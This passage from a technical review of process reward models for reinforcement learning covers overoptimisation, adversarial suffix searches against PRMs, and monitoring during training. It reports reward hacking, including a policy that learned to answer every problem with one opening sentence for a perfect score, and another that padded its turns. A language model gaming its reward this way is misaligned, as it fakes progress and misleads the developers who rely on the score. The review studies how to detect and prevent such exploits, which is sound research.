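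If no score can exceed 1, the policy has to use an exploit often to gain much from it. In the table, a KL limit of 0.5 would keep worthless outputs to about 13%, though it would also limit genuine improvement. Summing step scores weakens this protection, because an attempt with 100 steps can score up to 100.

### Overoptimisation in ordinary reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiments on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models that score whole responses to general instructions. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and supplied the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against the proxies, with either best-of-N or PPO, the gold reward rose at first and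 later fell while the proxy reward kept rising. They call this overoptimisation.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the change in gold reward:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger β means the gold reward starts to fall sooner, and larger proxies had a smaller β. If α were 0.6 and β were 0.1, best-of-N would reach its highest gold reward at d = 3, a KL divergence of 9, and would lose its whole gain by d = 6. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d = 3 corresponds to about 22,000 attempts. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

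In their PPO runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty did not raise it at any given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also found some support for static tests. They expected reward models with the same validation loss to be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 selection. However, they trained all these models on labels from the same gold model, and Gadetsky and colleagues found that PRMs trained on different kinds of labels can be exploited in different ways.

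More training data makes a reward model safer to optimise against, but only slowly. In a theoretical model with M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues prove that the greatest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, KL divergence)

The KL divergence that the data can support therefore grows with log M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds only about 6 to log M. The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) almost exactly (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted nearly as well (R² = 0.990).

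These experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that the true rewards of different outputs are independent, so it doesn't cover exploits that a policy learns on one problem and repeats on others. It gives a rough idea of how slowly safety improves with more data, but it doesn't provide a KL limit that a PRM developer could adopt.

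The same rise and fall occurs with different training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

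### Putting PRMs under increasing pressure

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied increasing pressure to PRMs for mathematics. They propose four criteria for a robust PRM:

- **Style invariance:** edits that change only the wording should not change the score.
- **Logic sensitivity:** edits that break the reasoning should lower the score substantially.
- **Adversarial resistance:** text found by an automated search should not raise the score of a flawed solution.
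- **Optimisation alignment:** a policy trained on the score should become more accurate.

The two models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The score for a whole solution was the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step score for Skywork.

For the first two criteria, they used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. The table shows the average change in score.

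| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

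Both PRMs' scores change little under the first four edits, as they should. The checking procedure may make this result look slightly better than it is, because people reviewed only the pairs with score changes above 0.5 and could discard faulty ones. Score changes under the other four edits vary widely. Qwen's scores usually change in response to changed numbers and false assumptions, while Skywork's barely change in response to a false assumption.

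Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions, with score changes clustered around −0.8, and that Qwen mostly misses them. The averages in their table show the opposite pattern, so it is unclear whether the two PRMs have opposite blind spots. Average changes also depend on the starting scores, since a solution that scores 0.2 can't lose more than 0.2.

For the third criterion, they used access to the PRM's internal calculations to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One string raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score on eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the average on eight solutions to problems from the following year's competition from 0.31 to 0.92.

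The added text had much less effect on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Its average score rose from 0.29 to 0.35 on the first eight solutions and from 0.32 to 0.39 on the others. For Qwen, even the best string found lowered the average, from 0.66 with no added text to 0.44. These figures are rough because there were so few solutions. A failed search doesn't prove that a PRM is safe, because a different search might succeed.

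For the last criterion, they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

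### What the rephrasing test measures

The policy trained on Skywork's score wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of its higher score came from style.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
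| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the average score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The researchers attribute that part to style and the rest to content. The policy still solved almost no training problems, so the rest may not reflect better reasoning. It could include wrong arguments that the PRM scores highly in any wording.

The 43% is also an imperfect measure of the effect of style. Training had selected wording that the PRM scored highly, so almost any rewording might lower the score somewhat. Rephrasing solutions from the untrained policy would have been a useful comparison, but the paper reports no such test on these problems.

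The result still shows how much a static test can miss. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by an average of 0.02. On solutions from a policy trained against the smaller one, it lowered the score by 0.17. The PRMs' difference in size may explain part of this gap, but an evaluator should repeat style tests on text from a policy trained on the score.

### Are PRMs only fluency detectors?

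Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but their own results contradict this for Qwen. When they changed the numbers in a question, the solution remained exactly as fluent, yet Qwen's average score fell by 0.85. Skywork's fell by 0.45, which is also hard to explain if the PRM responds only to fluency.

The training runs made genuine improvement very difficult because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solves so few AIME problems that even a reward for verified answers would have given it little to learn from. A policy that can't find correct solutions can raise its score only by making wrong ones look better. In the PURE experiments, 7-billion-parameter policies trained on easier problems, with only a PRM's score as the reward, gained several points of accuracy before they began to exploit the PRM. This suggests that the PRM judged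 more than fluency.

Qwen's failure has a simpler explanation. Like the nearly empty responses in the PURE experiments, the opening sentence contains no error for the PRM to penalise. Fan and colleagues' rule of giving zero to attempts without an answer would have blocked this exploit, though the policy might have found another.

Skywork's failure is stronger evidence against the PRM itself. Its score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it averaged above 0.8 on attempts that succeeded less than 4% of the time.

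The Qwen runs also show that a reward model can resist an adversarial search and still be unsafe to train on. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. A search for exploits therefore needs to include deletion, early stopping and changes to the whole attempt. Even then, it can't replace a trial training run.

Such a trial is most informative if the policy can already solve some of the problems and the reward includes every component planned for the full run. A small policy may make a PRM look worse than it is if the problems are too hard for the policy to genuinely improve. It may also make a PRM look safer than it is, as in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by similar amounts, but warned that their results might not hold for policies that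 can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

*Reward Under Attack* supports only the narrower conclusion that neither of the PRMs used in its training runs is safe as the sole reward for a weak policy on very hard problems. The paper doesn't give the settings of those runs, including the strength of any KL penalty, so readers can't tell how far the policies had to move before they failed. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process scores with verified outcomes and testing PRMs in training before deployment, and both steps are justified even without the broader claim about fluency.

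### Training a PRM against an adversary

If a PRM's faults lie outside its training data, one remedy is to train another model to find them. APRM, the method in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), does this. A generator is trained to turn correct steps from reference solutions into wrong steps that the PRM will accept. The generator gets +1 if it succeeds, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

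Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the PRM keeps training on errors it has already learned to detect. A program checks whether an altered step is wrong by comparing its mathematics with that of the reference step.

The errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out the two possible dice correctly but averaged their probabilities of rolling a 2 as if the dice were equally likely, which gives 1/4 instead of 2/9.

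Juneja and colleagues first used the PRM to guide four other models as they solved problems. They report an average lead of 3.4 percentage points over the best conventionally trained PRM, but one of the averages behind this figure is wrong: the printed averages for Gemma-3-27B differ by 12.6 points, even though the two PRMs differ by no more than 6.4 on any benchmark. A simple average of all the individual scores gives a lead of about 2.3 points.

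They also used GRPO to train Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems. The PRM runs combined process scores with a reward for the correct final answer.

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Conventional PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 61.4% | 23.3% |
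| APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% | 65.7% | 25.3% |

The policy trained with APRM did best on all five benchmarks, which is more encouraging than better answer selection alone. But the paper doesn't report how the PRM's score and the policy's accuracy changed during training. The final results can't show whether accuracy had begun to fall behind the score, or how much the final-answer reward prevented exploitation. The process reward was also the sum of the step scores, so it could have rewarded extra steps.

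The generator's restrictions are a larger reason for doubt. An altered step must be between half and twice as long as the original and closely resemble it in wording and meaning. These rules keep the errors plausible, but they exclude most of the exploits that policies have found in training. The generator can't replace a solution with an opening sentence, leave it blank or pad it with ten correct but useless steps. It also gets no reward for a correct step that makes no progress.

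The PRM still missed some ordinary mathematical errors. It accepted one proof that applied Jensen's inequality to x/(1 + x²) as if the function were concave for all positive x, although it is concave only up to √3. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator has trouble producing such errors.

They prove that an idealised version of the game converges to an equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy. They don't claim that the actual neural networks reach this equilibrium. Even if the networks did, the PRM would be prepared only for the errors that this generator is rewarded for making. A policy in training is rewarded differently and can rewrite the entire attempt.

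APRM is therefore a promising way to improve error detection, but its robustness under optimisation is largely untested. A direct test would be to train one policy on APRM's score alone and another on a conventional PRM's score, then compare how far each policy moves from its starting point before its accuracy begins to fall.

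## Keeping the validation current as the policy changes

A PRM's test results apply to the policy that generated the test attempts. Training keeps changing that policy, so a PRM that passed every test before the run can fail them halfway through, even if its parameters stay the same.

### Why a pass expires

For example, a policy solving two equations in two unknowns might be able to continue from the same prefix by either eliminating a variable or trying small whole numbers. Before training, it often makes mistakes during elimination, so it succeeds 30% of the time after starting elimination and 50% of the time after starting to try whole numbers. The PRM correctly scores these steps 0.3 and 0.5. Training then makes the policy good at elimination, and its success rate after that step rises to 80%, but the PRM still scores the step 0.3.

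If the algorithm uses the scores as one-step advantages, the update now favours trial and error by 0.2, although elimination is better by 0.3. This pushes the policy away from a method it has just learned. Using the outdated scores as a baseline does less harm, because it adds no bias, but it makes the updates noisier. For attempts that continue from the elimination step, the mean squared difference between the outcome and the score is 0.41, compared with 0.16 with up-to-date scores. With no baseline, it would be 0.80. A PRM that judges correctness avoids this problem because elimination was always a correct step.

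Test results for either kind of PRM may no longer hold once the policy reaches prefixes the test didn't cover. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) notes that most PRMs are trained on curated data and then frozen, which can make them brittle when the text they score changes. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial run before the main one, but it covers only the prefixes that the trial policy reached.

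Successes also become more common, so the same score can correspond to a higher chance of success. Suppose the policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, and half of the attempts that score 0.5 succeed. That score is then four times as common among successes as among failures. If the success rate rises to 80% and this ratio stays the same, 94% of attempts that score 0.5 will succeed. The scores are now badly calibrated, even though the AUC may not have changed.

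The failures that remain may also be harder to detect. If a PRM scores 80% of failures below every success and can't distinguish the other 20% from successes, its AUC is 0.9. Once training has eliminated the 80%, the PRM's AUC falls to 0.5.

### What to measure during a run

Some measurements take almost no extra work because training already generates the attempts. Others need labels or extra rollouts, so an evaluator can't repeat them as often.

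| Measurement | When | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length, number of steps, share of attempts cut off or without an answer | Every update | A sudden jump, or a steady rise without better results |
| Share of groups with identical or nearly identical scores | Every update | PRM scores bunch together while the attempts still differ in quality |
| PRM score and true reward on held-out problems | Every few updates | The score rises while the true reward stalls or falls |
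| Labels for the highest-scoring attempts | Every few updates | The same kind of failure keeps appearing |
| Within-problem AUC and step-ordering accuracy on fresh attempts | At selected checkpoints, and after any other warning | A fall towards 0.5 |

Small changes in true reward are mostly noise. With 500 held-out problems and one attempt at each, two equally good checkpoints can differ by about 6 percentage points, or two standard errors. Four attempts per problem reduce this to about 3 points.

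Length is an imperfect sign, because longer attempts aren't always worse and padding doesn't always make an attempt longer. Identical scores within a group can have different causes. If every attempt succeeds, the policy has probably mastered the problem. If the PRM gives every attempt a high score even though most are wrong, it no longer provides a useful signal.

Repeating a full step-ordering test takes a lot of compute. A smaller check is to keep 100 prefixes from the original test and have the current policy generate 100 rollouts from each, for 10,000 in total. The standard error of each prefix's estimated value is then at most 0.05, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 would be easy to detect. The evaluator still needs some fresh prefixes from the current policy, because rechecking old prefixes can't reveal faults at new ones.

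A run should stop if the PRM score keeps rising while the true reward falls by more than the noise at two successive checks. A jump in empty, unfinished or repetitive attempts justifies stopping immediately, because a policy in the PURE experiments learned one such exploit within five updates. Training should resume from a checkpoint before the decline, since correcting the PRM doesn't undo what the policy has learned. The exploits are worth keeping as labelled failures for the PRM's next round of training.

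Relabelling is the better response if the true reward is still rising but the AUC or step-ordering accuracy is falling, or if the values of the old prefixes have changed. If only the calibration has changed, GRPO may not need correction, but a baseline or GAE would benefit from it. These rules are inferences from failures in earlier experiments, and a developer would have to adapt them to the length and cost of the run. Liu and colleagues recommend judging a reward model for reinforcement learning by the quality of the policy it trains, not by the reward model's static accuracy alone.

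### A process reward that stopped helping

The video-editing experiments in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) show several of these measurements in a run that goes wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on film-trailer tasks: selecting clips, ordering them, trimming them into a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions for a fine cut. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn three times, each time as −1, 0 or +1. The training signal for a turn was the attempt's outcome advantage plus 0.5 times a process term, which compared the turn's average score with those of other attempts at the same turn number.

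The weight stayed at 0.5 in one run. In the other, it fell from 0.5 at update 20 to zero at update 30, following 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³ at update u, so it was 0.0625 by update 25. The table shows average scores over four attempts at each of 81 tasks from films held out of training.

| Training reward | Selection | Ordering | Rough cut | Fine cut | Overall | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
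| None (before training) | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + fixed process weight | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + decaying process weight | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 6.2% |

In the fixed-weight run, the process reward rose and the outcome reward fell after update 30. By the end, the policy averaged 82 turns per attempt, compared with 45 for the policy trained on outcomes alone, and made three times as many tool calls. Its selection score was about the same as if it had selected every clip.

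The judge's rubric may explain this. A turn that uncovers relevant new information earns +1, while routine file operations earn 0. An attempt that is still inspecting clips at a given turn can therefore score higher on that turn than one that is already saving its finished work.

Phasing out the process reward prevented the decline and gave the best overall score, mostly because of the fine cut. The longest tasks gained most, plausibly because their attempts mixed good and bad turns more, and an outcome reward doesn't distinguish between them. The policy kept some of the habits it had learned, averaging 57 turns and running out of budget more often than the policy trained on outcomes alone.

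Decaying the PRM's weight lowers the standard the PRM must meet, because its scores have to be useful only early in training, but the developer must know when to remove it. The researchers chose the decay interval after seeing the fixed-weight run fail, and they started the decaying run from that run's checkpoint at update 20. They also trained only once with each reward. On a new task, a developer would need monitoring or a trial run to choose the interval.

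### VeriGate: verified outcomes come first

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses verified outcomes, rather than a schedule, to decide when the PRM affects training. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem. If some succeed and some fail, the update is ordinary GRPO on the verified outcomes. If all eight succeed, the PRM stays off. The algorithm uses the PRM's step scores only if all eight fail.

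If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. This is 66% at p = 0.05 but only 6% at p = 0.3, so the PRM has less influence as the policy learns to solve the problem.

When the PRM passes the gate, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in the attempt. The algorithm subtracts the average of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a simple average over six mathematics benchmarks.

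| Training signal | GSM8K | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes, GRPO | 71.1% | 24.8% |
| Verified outcomes, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 71.8% | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM step scores | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM step scores, with the gate | 71.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step signal without the gate | 67.7% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 27.8% |

The gate clearly matters more than how VeriGate distributes credit among steps, since even the crude product of step scores works with the gate. The gain over outcome-only training is much smaller. The average gain over GRPO is 3.0 percentage points, more than two-thirds of which comes from AMC, and for a 7-billion-parameter policy the gain is 1.6 points. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% is an average of the relative changes on each benchmark.

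The ungated PRM's scores on all six benchmarks match those of the original PRM in the earlier PRISM experiment, so both papers appear to report the same run. That makes PRISM's 42.5% on GSM8K look worse, since verified outcomes alone reached 71.1%.

With the gate, the PRM can be less reliable on problems that the policy sometimes solves, because it can't override the verifier there. SWE-RM's hybrid reward protects verified successes in a similar way, and PURE mixes in verified answers for some problems. But VeriGate still relies entirely on the PRM for problems that the policy never solves. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy got no reward on 45.6% of MATH prompts and 82.9% of prompts from the harder DAPO-MATH set. The PRM's scores also tracked correctness much less closely on DAPO-MATH than on MATH-500, so the gate uses the PRM where it is least reliable.

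Adding up later scores, like summing step scores in general, can also reward length. Suppose two failed attempts have four and eight steps, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. After centring, but before division by the standard deviation, the average signal is −0.67 for a step in the short attempt and +0.33 for one in the long attempt. Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any shift or rescaling that applies equally to all the sums in a group. Raising every step's score by the same amount doesn't shift the sums equally, because it adds more to a sum that covers more steps.

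They also scored the final policies with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, which wasn't used in training. The policy trained on the product of Qwen's step scores averaged 0.51 under Qwen's PRM but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. This comparison is useful for monitoring because a score that rises under only one PRM suggests exploitation. It doesn't show that either policy succeeded, since the verifier accepted fewer than 2% of each policy's answers.

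A gated PRM is also hard to validate on the groups that matter, because they contain no successes. The within-problem AUC is undefined for these groups, and rollouts by the current policy may fail from every step. A stronger policy's rollouts could show which steps are promising, although a step that helps the stronger policy may not help the current one.

### PRIME: updating the PRM during training

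Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, tackle the expiry problem directly. Their method, PRIME, retrains the PRM during the run on verified outcomes from the current policy, with no step labels. It uses a construction from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), in which the PRM is itself a language model. The reward for a token is

β × log [probability under the PRM / probability under a reference model]

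where β is a constant. The PRM learns by adding up these rewards over an attempt, converting the total to a probability, and comparing it with the verified outcome. The policy then trains on the token rewards together with the outcome. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

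The order of updates can also matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related system that updates its reward model before using it to score the rest of the batch, so that the scores reflect the policy's latest outputs.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved the average result on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the model before reinforcement learning. This shows that PRIME can train a policy, but not how much the PRM contributed. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison with GRPO on verified outcomes alone.

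| Starting model | Verified outcomes only | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

PRIME helped slightly on the two Qwen models and hurt slightly on the two Llama models. One possible reason is that its training constrains only the total reward of a finished attempt. If a two-step attempt should total 2, step rewards of 3 and −1 fit the outcome as well as −1 and 3. Training on fresh outcomes keeps the total up to date but doesn't ensure that the right step gets the credit.

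The last column shows Gao and colleagues' alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM). It uses the same ratio of probabilities, averaged over the tokens so far, but trains the result at every prefix to predict the outcome. On Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 25.4 to 39.1. The gains in policy training were smaller, and almost zero on the largest Llama model.

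IPVRM also corrects for changing base rates during online updates. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, a PRM can get a low error by predicting success every time. IPVRM therefore gives each success a weight of 0.05 and each failure a weight of 0.95, so the two groups have equal total weight. It also shifts the decision boundary according to the problem's success rate. These adjustments help the PRM learn from rare failures, but its scores no longer estimate the probability of success, so an evaluator shouldn't expect a low ECE.

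If the PRM is updated during training, it no longer has to judge every future version of the policy correctly, because an exploit that produces wrong answers soon appears in the training data as a failure. But the policy may learn an exploit faster than the updates can correct it, and outcome labels won't reveal an exploit if the verifier also marks its answers correct. The evaluator also has to repeat the tests after each update, using outcomes that the PRM hasn't trained on.

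The method can't be used on tasks without verified outcomes, which is where developers would most like a PRM as a substitute. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks with binary outcome rewards.

### PRMs that report their own reliability

If a PRM could signal which of its scores were unreliable, training could give those scores less weight. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (May 2026), Li and colleagues describe BetaPRM, which outputs both a success probability μ and a concentration κ. Together they define a beta distribution, a spread of plausible success probabilities, with standard deviation

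√[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)]

For a score of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.20 at κ = 4 and 0.05 at κ = 100. BetaPRM learns from the number of successes in 16 rollouts, and its loss is large when it assigns high confidence to a probability that doesn't fit the count.

In best-of-16 selection, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. Another method used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling and where to rewrite a solution, which cut token use by 17% to 34% and improved accuracy. None of these experiments involved training a policy.

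BetaPRM's confidence applies to its value estimates for the policy that generated its labels. After training on many successful and unsuccessful rollouts from that policy, it may give the elimination step a value of 0.3 with high confidence. It will still give 0.3 with the same confidence when the step's value under the current policy has reached 0.8.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate these two sources of error:

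score − current value = (score − labelling policy's value) + (labelling policy's value − current value)

For the elimination step, the first part is 0 and the second is −0.5. BayesianPRM (October 2026) addresses the first part by combining several predictions from one network, giving more weight to those it expects to be reliable, and the second by shifting weight toward the lower predictions. On four benchmarks with images, its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM and 0.286 for BetaPRM. Its best-of-16 accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 55.0% and 55.7%. BetaPRM's ECE was higher than the standard PRM's, so estimating reliability doesn't guarantee better calibrated scores.

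Lowering the predictions makes sense only if the labelling policy is stronger than the policy using the PRM. That is often true at the start of training, but a successful run can make the policy being trained the stronger one. Suppose three equally weighted predictions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a moderate setting, the correction lowers their average from 0.40 to about 0.29. This reduces the error if the true value is 0.3, but increases it if training has raised the true value to 0.8.

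Qiao and colleagues didn't test their model in reinforcement learning either. Reliability estimates could lower the standard a reward model must meet if they consistently flagged the scores that would mislead the policy, so that the algorithm could ignore those scores. So far they have only improved selection among a fixed policy's attempts. A policy could also learn to write text that earns both a high score and a high reliability estimate, so both need testing on fresh attempts during training.

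## Whether a numerical pass mark can be justified

A developer might like to replace all these tests with one rule, such as "train on a PRM only if its AUC is at least 0.75". Such a rule is cheap to apply, and it stops a team from lowering its standards after a disappointing result. The argument for it has three premises:

1. PRMs with a higher AUC produce better policies, and below some level training does more harm than good.
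2. That level is about the same for different tasks, policies and training algorithms.
3. An evaluator can measure the AUC precisely enough to tell which side of the level a PRM is on.

The same argument applies to ProcessBench F1 or step-ordering accuracy, and it fails if any one of the premises is false.

### Do higher scores predict better policies?

Most of the evidence comes from reward models that score whole responses to general requests, so it applies to PRMs only by analogy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear counterexample to predicting from accuracy. It tested two language models that compare a pair of responses, write a justification and then choose the better response.

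| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right choice for a wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Right choice for a wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (in pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give shares of the correct choices. The two models' accuracies are almost identical. When each model supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained on Qwen3-14B's judgements kept improving on benchmarks of reasoning, coding and instruction following, but the other policy's average score collapsed.

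Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the justifications. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can earn reward by adding bullet points. To measure this fault, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare each justification with a reference. Their "fidelity score" is the share of pairs for which both the choice and the justification are right.

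Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while fidelity correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures rest on about seven reward models, and the collapsed run strongly affects them. Without RRM-32B, the printed scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the policy's own model family, which may have helped it. The experiment shows that a reward model can have a serious fault even when its accuracy is similar to that of others, but it is too small to support a pass mark for fidelity. Most PRMs output a number without a justification, so the fidelity score doesn't apply to them.

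The 17 PPO runs that Malik and colleagues used to test RewardBench 2 provide more data. The policy's average before training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine well matched to the policy and prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three well matched, but with deliberately flipped training preferences | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
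| Three built on a different model, Llama Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |
| Two with training prompts unlike those in PPO | 66.7, 65.6 | 57.0, 58.5 |

Benchmark score and training result have a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but mostly because of the three with flipped preferences. Among the nine well-matched models the correlation is −0.26, so the benchmark would not have helped a developer choose between reasonable candidates.

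A cut-off of 45 would have rejected the three spoiled reward models and kept all nine good ones. It would also have approved the highest-scoring reward model, which improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues therefore call benchmark accuracy a prerequisite for good training, but not sufficient for it. That seems right, so a very low score is a good reason to investigate or reject a reward model, but a high score isn't a good reason to approve one.

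In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe accuracy on their own benchmark as a faithful predictor of training results. The benchmark tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. Accuracy on it had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. But the comparison covers only six reward models, and the least accurate of them produced the second-best policy. Random rankings of six items would correlate at 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

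Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy comes from roughly 1,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This makes the accuracies fairly precise, but not the correlation, which is still calculated from six reward models.

Other benchmarks have been worse at predicting training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation for RewardBench 2 as well, and found that accuracy on the prompts used in training was substantially more predictive. It recommends testing reward models on prompts close to those the policy will train on.

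No published study seems to correlate PRMs' scores on a step-level benchmark with training results across a range of models. Agrawal and colleagues note in their work on PRISM that earlier research focused on the accuracy of PRMs and overlooked their effect on policy learning. *Robo2Process* (2026) comes close to such a study. It compares 13 models' understanding of robot tasks with the accuracy of their reward predictions and finds a rank correlation of 0.80, but the accuracy of reward predictions is another static measurement, and the comparison involved no policy training.

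The compute needed for training runs helps explain the gap. Even if the true correlation were 0.6, a study would need about 19 PRMs for its 95% interval to be likely to exclude 0.2. Each PRM needs at least one training run, and each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs. Without such a study, a cut-off on a PRM benchmark is a guess.

### One number for different tasks and optimisers

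Even if a developer ran enough experiments to find a reliable cut-off for one project, it might be wrong for the next. A pooled AUC depends partly on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems, and in the SWE-RM experiments two verifiers with nearly equal AUCs differed by more than ten points in best-of-32 selection.

PRMs can also be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Qiao and colleagues removed one set of geometry problems from a dataset, then trained a PRM for visual reasoning on the rest. They estimated the true values with the same policy that produced the training labels, so any error had to come from the PRM. It was still unreliable on unseen problems, and more so on problems unlike its training data. Passing a test on familiar problems would therefore have been weak evidence that the PRM was reliable on the others.

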